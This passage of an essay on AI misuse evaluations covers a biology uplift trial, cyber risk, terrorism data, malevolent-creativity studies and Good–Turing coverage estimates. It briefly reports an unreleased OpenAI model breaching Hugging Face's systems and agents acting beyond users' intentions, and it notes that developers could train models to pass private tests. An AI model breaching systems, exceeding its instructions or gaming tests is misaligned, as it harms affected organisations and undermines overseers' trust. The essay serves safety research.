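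Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks and finished the cell-culture task about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps monitored. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. That range includes both no benefit and the doubling in the invented example.

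Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while participants with AI became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated online video as more useful than any single AI model. If would-be attackers share the impression of the group without AI, AI could attract some of them to projects they are unlikely to finish.

Even a larger trial of this kind would not measure the starting chance that decides the ranking in the example. The participants had an equipped laboratory, materials and pay, and nobody was trying to catch them. About 6% finished the core tasks. If everything else a real attacker would have to do went right one time in 60, the overall chance would be about 0.1%, the break-even point, but nobody knows whether one in 60 is even close to the right figure.

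### Wrong advice and missing skill

A reanalysis from November 2026 suggests that the novices failed only partly because they lacked tacit knowledge, which is the explanation most people would give. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND read the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem in the most difficult task, where the AI group requested materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

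Why the novices failed affects how long the trial's result will last. If they lacked manual skill, a better model would help them only a little, but if the model misinformed them, an accurate one would remove that obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice, though they didn't test it with new volunteers in a laboratory. Novices using the better models may simply fail at a later step.

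*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by scientists at SecureBio, argues that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience as a safeguard, because some biological misuse would require only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues' cell-culture result gives this argument some support. They had expected the task to be difficult without a mentor, yet more than half of the people who had only the internet managed it. The result also suggests that many novices don't need AI to acquire a basic skill. However, Aum Shinrikyo's scientists had basic skills too, and their biological weapons failed. Jia and colleagues draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which makes them good judges of what a task requires but perhaps poor judges of how hard a beginner would find it.

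GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial about every six months, because careful studies take longer than companies take to release models. It adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. They could underestimate it because volunteers may give up sooner than a fanatic would, or overestimate it because volunteers have a stocked laboratory and a fanatic doesn't. The paper also recommends that researchers start designing trials in which the participants are experts. These would be harder to run, but OpenAI's Critical threshold partly concerns experts who create new threats, and trials with undergraduates can't test that.

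GovAI advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. This reasoning is probably the best defence of the developers' caution about biology. Waiting for proof is reasonable when the first failure would be small, but in biology it could be a pandemic.

### Cyber capability and cyber risk

Cyberattacks take place on computers, so a model can both advise an attacker and carry out the attack. The attacker needs no laboratory, and the model can supply much of the skill. OpenAI already rates its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

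*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, January 2025) argues that a strong capability still isn't the same as a large risk. The paper accepts that the capabilities are growing, and cites a Google project that in 2024 gave the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. But it argues that a risk assessment needs to establish what could go wrong, how often it would happen, and how much harm it would do. A benchmark identifies something that could go wrong and gives only partial evidence about how often it would happen. Whether criminals adopt a capability also depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more victims at once, is easy to use and helps them avoid defences.

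Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which can write fluent messages, in November 2022. An industry group recorded a sharp fall that year, after a provider of free web addresses shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that criminals had probably never been short of well-written emails, and that finding somewhere to send victims was the more important constraint.

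Lukošiūtė and Swanda also warn that researchers can spend years on a threat that attackers ignore. A 2013 paper showed that tiny changes to an image can fool an AI system, and more than 7,700 of the papers that cite it deal with such attacks on image recognition. But people who want to fool a camera usually wear a mask, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case in which criminals had used altered images of this kind to cause harm.

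The point about adoption is still sound, but their estimate of the danger is out of date. They tested chatbots as assistants that answered technical questions, found that the chatbots would answer but were only moderately accurate, and judged the risk moderate. An unreleased OpenAI model has since breached Hugging Face's real systems. An attacker who can hand over a whole attack to AI has much more reason to use it than one who gets help with an email.

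Murray and colleagues tried to connect capability with risk by estimating how scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks would change each factor in their risk formula. In seven of nine scenarios, the leading models of late 2025 increased the estimated risk. The increase wasn't consistently larger for beginners or for experts. When the researchers assumed AI could reliably do every task in the benchmarks, their estimates rose significantly further.

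The figure of seven in nine is based largely on estimates by AI models, not on measurements. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario. For the rest, the team used AI models that played the part of experts, and one human specialist checked their answers for implausible values. In the one scenario with both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts predicted a smaller total risk than the humans did. They were also more certain, particularly about the most capable AI, for which there was the least evidence.

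The case for cyber evaluations therefore differs from the case for biological ones. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so small improvements in attacks can add up to large losses without any catastrophe. Evaluators can also compare their predictions with frequent real incidents. However, the harm is mostly financial, and the attackers are mostly criminals and governments. Cyber testing looks well justified, but mostly for reasons other than the threat from lone actors who want to kill people.

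### The cost of attention

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), who combined Cronin's criteria with the MURDEROUS list in their article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, object to how much attention analysts give to hypothetical catastrophes. They accept that counterterrorism must include preparing for unlikely disasters. But governments have limited money and attention, and what goes to AI-enabled terrorism can't go to other threats.

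They also worry about an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Someone expresses a fear, others repeat it, and people find it more plausible the more often they hear it, until officials feel they have to act whether or not the evidence has improved.

Their example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction was an important part of the justification for the war, though not the only reason for it. In the parliamentary debate before the invasion, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, criticised those who disputed the link between terrorism and such weapons. Glazzard and colleagues think a more sober view of what terrorists could do might have led to more caution.

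The example shows how much harm an exaggerated fear can do, but paying virologists to test a chatbot is not comparable to an invasion. The tests also don't obviously take money from the police. The argument that they displace other work is more convincing inside the company, where biological tests, cyber tests and any future tests for conventional attacks compete for the same specialists and the same weeks before a release.

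Glazzard and colleagues, like Brobst, complain about speculative catastrophes. But Brobst wants developers to do more about AI and conventional attacks, whereas Glazzard and colleagues doubt that AI has significantly improved terrorists' capability at all. They also consider cyberattacks by states and organised criminals a potentially far greater danger than AI-enabled terrorism, in both likelihood and impact. Developers who followed their advice might keep testing cybersecurity, cut back on testing for terrorism risks, and do little of what Brobst asks.

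Relying on evidence rather than imagination also works better for some threats than others. Analysts who underestimate vehicle attacks can correct the mistake after the first few, but those who underestimate a pandemic find out only when many people are already dying. Evaluators can therefore reasonably demand less evidence for a pandemic, but they should still demand some, because otherwise every frightening story would qualify.

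### What information adds to a conventional attack

The claim that AI adds little to simple attacks is convincing for knives and cars. Explosives and coordinated shootings are harder, and Brobst's case depends on them. In Breaking Defense, he compares the Boston and Oklahoma City bombings, relying partly on what the attackers had read. The Boston bombers followed a magazine, while the Oklahoma City bombers had several manuals as well as their military training. He adds that making information easier to get makes people more likely to use it, even if it was already public.

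However much a chatbot could add to such reading, the comparison shows that the developers' defence doesn't account for AI increasing the number killed in each attack, which is Brobst's worry. In the invented example, AI makes conventional attacks slightly more likely to succeed, but each success still kills two people. If AI also raised that average to four, conventional attacks would cause 60 extra deaths a year instead of 10, and the ranking against biology would be much closer.

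Heavy tails make this possibility hard to check. Suppose that AI reduced the exponent for attacks that kill at least 10 people from 2.4 to 2.3. Among those attacks, the share killing at least 1,000 would rise by almost 60%, and the average death toll would rise from about 35 to 43. But the change in the exponent would be no larger than the margin of error in Clauset and Woodard's estimate, which is based on forty years of attacks. Many people could die before such a shift could be detected.

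This doesn't establish that AI is having such an effect, and the public cases so far don't show one. But it does mean that developers can't cite the lack of a visible rise in deaths as evidence that conventional attacks need no testing. Brobst is right to ask them to weigh "the probability of threats" as well as their magnitude, but nobody can measure that probability well for either kind of attack. Trials with harmless tasks could at least estimate what AI adds to planning and technical work, and would cost far less than eight weeks in a biology laboratory.

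### Grey swans

Broekaert and Clarke take a position between the two camps. They expect AI to aggravate the worst cases more than the likelier ones. To classify the worst cases, they use Nassim Nicholas Taleb's idea of the black swan, an event with an extreme impact that nothing in past experience convincingly pointed to and that people explain only afterwards. They class an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack with CBRN weapons as a grey swan, which is also unlikely and very harmful but which analysts can foresee.

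They consider it almost certain that more Islamic State supporters will ask chatbots for personal advice on planning attacks. They cite an 18-year-old whom police arrested in Vienna in April 2025. Investigators found conversations with ChatGPT about violent fantasies and explosives, but no imminent plot. Their paper is about Islamic State and its supporters, so it may not apply to lone actors who belong to other movements or to none.

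The classification is useful because it shows which dangers developers can test for directly. They can test for a grey swan because somebody has already described it, and most biological evaluations do this, but a list of known dangers can't include a black swan. Broekaert and Clarke recommend that officials explore a wide range of unlikely but plausible attacks and stop assuming that terrorists will use a technology the way their own side would. Analysts once dismissed the danger of terrorist drones because they pictured large military aircraft, which American air power could easily shoot down, but Islamic State used small commercial drones.

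They call September 11 the archetypal black swan, which can be consistent with Clauset and Woodard's finding that its death toll was not a statistical outlier. In 2000, a statistician could have estimated a substantial chance that some attack would eventually kill thousands of people, but could not have predicted from a curve fitted to death tolls that hijackers would fly airliners into buildings. Clauset and colleagues filed the attack under "other" because none of the standard weapon categories covered the way the hijackers had used a familiar form of transport.

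## How evaluators could sample attackers' creativity

Most attackers copy, so tests drawn from past attacks should include most of what lone actors will try next year, but they will leave out whatever a pioneer does first. A test set's coverage is the share of a model's possible misuses that it samples. Tech Against Terrorism's July benchmark sampled 26 of the roughly 150 uses on the organisation's own list, or about 17%. The benchmark's coverage of everything attackers might do with AI is unknown, because nobody has a complete list.

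Evaluators could extend such lists by asking people, or AI models, to imagine what an attacker would do. Psychologists have run a mild version of this exercise for years.

### Scoring harmful ideas

Malevolent creativity means producing ideas that are new and meant to harm. The creativity researchers David Cropley, James Kaufman and Arthur Cropley set out the concept in a 2008 paper on terrorism and crime. *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* (2025), a review by psychologists in Austria and the Netherlands, reports that research then grew quickly. It distinguishes malevolent creativity from negative creativity, which does harm through carelessness.

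In *Malevolent creativity in terrorist organizations*, Gill, Horgan and colleagues (2013) describe terrorist groups as both imitative and innovative, and observe that researchers had modelled the imitation much more thoroughly than the creativity. GNET treats creativity as the step that produces a new idea and innovation as the step that turns it into something practical.

Laboratory studies mostly measure the first step. In the Malevolent Creativity Test, volunteers read about everyday injustices, such as a neighbour who breaks a promise to pay for work, and think of original ways to take revenge. Raters score the ideas for originality and harmfulness, and the final score is the number of harmful ideas they consider at least moderately original. Other researchers ask for unusual uses of a household object and count the harmful ones. That method is flawed because someone who lists fifty uses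 will probably include more harmful ones than someone who lists five, even without wishing to hurt anyone.

This scoring suits creativity research better than misuse evaluation. Harmful but unoriginal ideas add nothing to the final score, yet they are the kind lone actors usually carry out. Evaluators should keep the unoriginal ideas and record how many people had each, because an idea that occurs independently to many volunteers may also occur to many attackers.

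### Chatbots with and without constraints

Hunter and Elson (2025), in *AI-Driven Malevolent Creativity*, studied how people use chatbots while thinking of new and harmful responses to a social threat (one from other people). They compared AI tools constrained by ethical guidelines with unconstrained tools and found that the constraints suppressed harmful ideas. They conclude that safeguards are helpful overall and can prevent attacks at the planning stage.

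A conference poster by the same researchers, *AI Made Me Do It?* (Theobald, d'Amato and colleagues), describes one such experiment. They recruited 180 people online and told them that a fictional opposing team had threatened them. Each person had five minutes to gather information before describing a prank against the other team. Sixty-four could consult a chatbot resembling ChatGPT, 47 could question an avatar that answered aloud, and 69 had only a digital notebook. The researchers measured how original, good and harmful the pranks were.

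Theobald and colleagues had expected AI to increase all three. People who used AI to gather information did have more original ideas, but the people with only a notebook had the most harmful ones. The researchers infer that publicly available AI prevented harmful ideas. Their experiment can't show that safeguards were the reason, because it included no unconstrained AI for comparison. Spending five minutes typing questions may also have mattered, since it left people less time to dwell on the other team. Hunter and Elson's comparison is better suited to isolating the effect of safeguards, because people used AI with and without them.

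A less reassuring result from the poster is that ideas were more harmful when people used the chatbot to evaluate them. People probably chose for themselves how to use it, so this may only reflect that the most malicious people were the keenest on feedback. The experiment is also weak evidence about requests that involve serious violence, because a prank is mild enough that a chatbot might help with it.

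Even so, these studies measure whether a model changes what a person wants to try, which misuse evaluations usually ignore. A later study, *Examining Agentic AI-Human Collaboration in Malevolent Creativity* (d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues, 2026), had people give harmful planning tasks to an AI agent and looked at what happened when the agent went against or beyond their intentions. People's willingness to act on the agent's work depended heavily on whether it had behaved as they expected. If attackers react the same way, unreliable agents may be putting some of them off, and that accidental protection will weaken as agents improve.

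### How far volunteers resemble attackers

Matthijs Baas's experiments found that people under social threat have more aggressive ideas, but he is cautious about applying such findings to terrorism. In PsyPost's *Social threat unlocks the dark side of creativity, study finds* (2019), he says "it is a big leap to malevolent creativity in the real world".

Researchers can recruit criminals more easily than terrorists. For *Criminal Genius or Everyday Villain?*, Perchtold-Stefan, Szabó and colleagues gave a shortened version of the revenge test to 368 Romanian men: 140 inmates of a maximum-security prison, 122 police officers who worked in or around it, and 106 members of the public. Each man could offer one idea for each of six situations. About 23% offered no harmful ideas, and this share was similar in all three groups.

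Among the rest, prisoners averaged 0.95 ideas that were both harmful and original, the public 1.06 and the police 1.46. The difference between prisoners and the public was far from statistically significant. The difference between prisoners and police was significant, but not after the researchers adjusted for age and education.

This is mildly good news for evaluators, because ordinary volunteers seem to have about as many original harmful ideas as convicted criminals. But Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues compared the number and quality of the ideas, not their content, so two groups could get the same score without sharing any ideas. The prisoners are also an imperfect substitute for lone actors, because nearly half were in prison for nonviolent offences and the police had caught all of them.

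People's test scores are only weakly related to how they say they behave. The 2025 review reports correlations of 0.14 to 0.36, and even at 0.36, one measure accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other. Revenge fantasies are common, but revenge is much rarer. Volunteers can therefore supply ideas but are a poor guide to which ones an attacker would choose. The review recommends asking people to judge how well each of their ideas would work in practice. Their answers would give evaluators some information about which ideas people would choose, although a volunteer who risks nothing may judge differently from someone who expects to die or go to prison.

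### Four sources of ideas

Volunteers are only one possible source, and governments and researchers have tried several others.

| Source | What it samples | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Records of real incidents | Methods that attackers chose and investigators discovered | First uses, and misuse that nobody noticed |
| Panels of specialists | Methods that experts know to be feasible | Crude or eccentric choices, and blind spots that experts share |
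| Novelists and other outsiders | Ideas that officials would not normally consider | Dull methods that make poor stories |
| Automated search | Many combinations of features that somebody has defined | Features that nobody defined, and attackers' preferences |

The best evidence covers real incidents. *Predicting Novel Terrorism*, by Lampe, Herschinger and colleagues, calls an attack novel if its combination of weapon type, attack type, target type and country had not appeared in the Global Terrorism Database since 1970. Of 93,110 attacks between 2005 and 2016, only 3,111 were novel, so nearly 97% repeated a combination already recorded in the same country. This definition overstates invention by counting a familiar method as new when it first reaches another country, but it also understates invention because its categories are too broad to register many small changes.

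Researchers can also describe past attacks in more detail. *Measuring Tactical Innovation in Terrorist Attacks* (Logan, Ligon and Derrick, 2019) found that innovation in real attacks had three dimensions: novelty, relevance and elegance. An evaluator could use ratings on these dimensions to check whether a set of tests includes more than the most obvious methods.

The record of AI incidents is short. Hunter and Elson (2025), in *Malevolent Creativity*, announced a plan to catalogue both documented and plausible malicious uses of AI agents and robots, drawing on threat reports, chat logs and court documents. Evaluators would need to separate the two kinds, since only documented uses are evidence of what attackers prefer.

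Specialists know what is technically possible, but they have a mixed record of predicting what other people will do. The specialists and forecasters Active Site consulted overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory, and military analysts underestimated terrorist drones. In both cases somebody had already thought of the possibility and the mistake was in judging it, so a larger panel might not have helped.

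The case for consulting outsiders became popular after the September 11 attacks, when the commission that investigated them partly blamed a failure of imagination. The US Department of Homeland Security's Analytic Red Cell programme invited people from outside government, including the thriller writer Brad Meltzer, to imagine what terrorists might do. In 2020 France's defence ministry launched Red Team Défense, in which science fiction writers and illustrators worked with military and scientific advisers to imagine conflicts that might occur between 2030 and 2060.

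Neither programme seems to have published a test of whether its outsiders foresaw more than ordinary analysts did, and most of the French scenarios are set too far ahead to check. Some evidence in the outsiders' favour comes from Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, who told the September 11 commission that his worry before 2001 about aircraft as weapons owed more to Tom Clancy's novels than to intelligence warnings. But thriller writers have invented thousands of plots, so a few were bound to resemble something real. Clarke's worry also did not prevent the attacks, which suggests that the government had trouble not only coming up with ideas but also deciding which to act on.

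Automated search can produce far more test cases than any panel. One method, MAP-Elites, sorts possible solutions into a grid according to their features and keeps the best one found for each square, so it returns a varied collection. SciTechDaily's *New research challenges the myth that AI stifles human creativity* describes a harmless use, in which more than 800 people designed virtual cars using a system that showed them a wide range of options. In 2024 a team led by researchers at Meta adapted the method to generate varied safety tests for AI models.

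Such searches are good at finding requests that a model handles badly. There is much less reason to think they find the requests attackers would make, because people choose the grid's features and the computer only fills it in. Asking a model for ideas might give even less variety. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment with 486 people on a harmless creative task. Quality rose but the ideas became more alike when the model took the lead in refining them. When it instead asked questions and left people to do more of the thinking, the ideas were still good and became more diverse. Evaluators who want variety should probably keep people involved.

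### Movie-plot threats

The security technologist Bruce Schneier has long objected to planning around imaginative scenarios. In 2005 he used the term "movie-plot threats" for attacks so specific and vivid that they could come from a film. People remember them easily and fear them more than they should. A government that defends against one such plot wastes its money if the terrorists choose another, so Schneier would rather fund investigation, intelligence and emergency response, which are useful whatever the terrorists do.

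Evaluators who ask novelists for help face a serious problem, because a good story is full of details and every added detail makes an event less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 how easily people forget this. They asked one group to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown over a thousand people, and another group the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the first group's estimate should have included floods caused by a California earthquake.

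Evaluators can reply that the people who imagine threats need not be the ones who judge how likely they are. The judges would see only the general kind of misuse, without the story, so a scenario would get no extra attention for being vivid. They would start from how often similar things have happened, then adjust for cost, skill and whatever AI might change. Evaluators could then drop the least likely kinds or give them fewer tests.

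The filter would work best for familiar methods, where the judges have a base rate to start from. For a method nobody has used, they would be guessing, and they might reject an idea that a pioneer is about to try. Evaluators could reduce this risk by reserving a small part of the testing budget for unlikely but very harmful kinds of attack, whatever the judges say.

Evaluators can also apply Schneier's preference for general defences to testing. Advice on planning or avoiding detection is useful in many attacks, so an evaluator who tests for it doesn't have to guess which attack a person has in mind. The benchmark results suggest that models often give such advice.

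### Newspapers as a warning

Lampe and colleagues tried to predict novelty without relying on imagination. They matched 42,252 attacks by 1,121 known organisations with more than two million English-language newspaper articles, and used software to measure the kinds of words journalists wrote about each organisation after an attack.

The amount of coverage did not predict whether an organisation would attack again or do something novel. However, organisations were more likely to commit a novel attack later if the articles used more words related to anger, sadness, insight or affiliation. Lampe and colleagues think journalists' descriptions may contain useful information about an organisation's aims and circumstances, but they don't suggest that the articles caused the attacks.

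This is far from usable as a warning system. In 84% of the cases the researchers analysed, the organisation later committed a novel attack, so a forecaster who always predicted one would usually be right. The researchers tested 17 measures of language and found five significant links. Chance alone would produce about one, so the pattern may be real, but they did not check it against attacks left out of the analysis.

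Lampe and colleagues also found that novel attacks killed 55% more people than other attacks and wounded 78% more, after adjusting for region, year, type of attack and type of target. In the unadjusted figures, however, novelty and deaths were uncorrelated. Novel attacks made up about 4% of attacks by known organisations and so caused roughly 4% of the deaths. An evaluator who tested only familiar methods would have missed little of the harm in those years. Even if there had been one more novel attack, on the scale of September 11, their share of deaths would have risen only to about 6%.

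None of this helps much with lone actors, because someone who has never attacked has no earlier attack for journalists to describe. Lampe and colleagues acknowledge that prediction may be impossible for unaffiliated individuals, and suggest that social media might be a better source.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

Evaluators could at least estimate how much they have failed to imagine. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to do this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is:

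**chance that the next item is of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of items in the sample**

Suppose evaluators collect 200 items and sort them into kinds, and 40 kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next item will be of a new kind is 40 ÷ 200, or 20%, so the kinds already in the sample should account for about 80% of further items.

This works because the next item should be about as likely to be of a new kind as the last one was. In the sample, 40 of the 200 items are the only ones of their kind. If any of the 200 was equally likely to have arrived last, there was a 20% chance that the last arrival was a new kind. The estimate is fairly rough for a sample this small. If another 15 kinds appeared exactly twice, a standard formula would give a 95% range of about 12% to 28%.

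The result depends on how finely evaluators sort the attacks. If they sort only by broad type of weapon, hardly any kind will appear just once and coverage will look excellent. If they count every small difference, each attack will be its own kind and the estimated missing share will be 100%. The estimate also measures frequency, not harm, so the missing 20% could include the most dangerous kind.

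Software testers already use this method in fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find faults. In 2018, the computer scientist Marcel Böhme proposed that testers treat program behaviours like species and use Good–Turing to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour. The method suits fuzzing because testers control how the inputs are generated and can produce millions of them. But the most efficient fuzzers adjust their inputs based on earlier results, and in 2021 Böhme and colleagues showed that this biases the estimate.

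Nobody seems to have published a Good–Turing estimate for AI misuse. The formula assumes that the sample and the next item come from the same source, and that assumption fails when the testers aren't attackers. If evaluators ask 200 chefs to name a dish, they can estimate the chance that the next chef will name a new one, but they will learn little about what people cook at home. Similarly, a panel of testers could run out of new ideas without finding the method most attackers would choose.

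Testers can also distort the estimate. If they discuss their ideas, they will repeat one another, so fewer kinds will appear only once and coverage will look better than it is. If their instructions reward originality, the opposite will happen. Copying by real attackers causes a similar problem. After a much-publicised attack, many cases may be of the same kind, and the sample will look nearly complete until attackers move on to something else.

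AI companies have the most suitable data, because they can see what people who seem to intend violence ask for. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in a single quarter, which would be about as large a sample as the one in the example. The company could sort the referrals by kind and publish the total and the number of kinds that appeared only once. The sample would still leave out people who escaped notice or used a model on their own computer.

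A cruder check would not require testers to resemble attackers. Evaluators could fix their list of kinds at the start of a year and count how many of the cases investigators discover that year fit it. If 27 out of 30 did, the list's coverage would be about 90%, with a 95% range from about 73% to 98%. Specialists, novelists and automated systems could all submit lists, and the results would show which source was worth paying for. Evaluators would have to limit the length of the lists, since a list of everything imaginable would always score highest.

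### What evaluators can publish

A list of ways to misuse AI could help an attacker. According to ABC News, GAO therefore redacted specific results and information about the models from its report, and shared its findings with the AI companies that asked for them. The public still learned what kinds of attack GAO had tested, how many chatbots it had used, and that all of them had produced feasible information.

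An idea alone is probably less dangerous than an example, since the attack in Nice did far more to spread vehicle attacks than al-Qaeda's magazine had. But an official test can provide some of the assurance that an example does. An attacker who read GAO's unredacted results, for instance, would learn which plans experts considered workable, while a novelist's untested idea would offer no such assurance. Evaluators should therefore guard ideas that passed their tests more closely than untested ones.

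Evaluators can still safely publish how they recruited testers, how many ideas they collected, how they sorted them, how often models refused and what their coverage estimate was. Readers can't learn anything about the ideas themselves from the two numbers in a Good–Turing estimate. Keeping the test questions private also helps because a developer that could see them might train its model to refuse those questions without making it safer in general.

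Secrecy also makes bad work hard to detect. Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the evaluators tested realistic requests or far-fetched scenarios, or whether they defined a "kind" so broadly that high coverage was guaranteed. A reviewer independent of the developer and the evaluators could read the full list in confidence, re-sort a sample of the ideas without seeing the original categories, and publish how closely the two sortings agreed.
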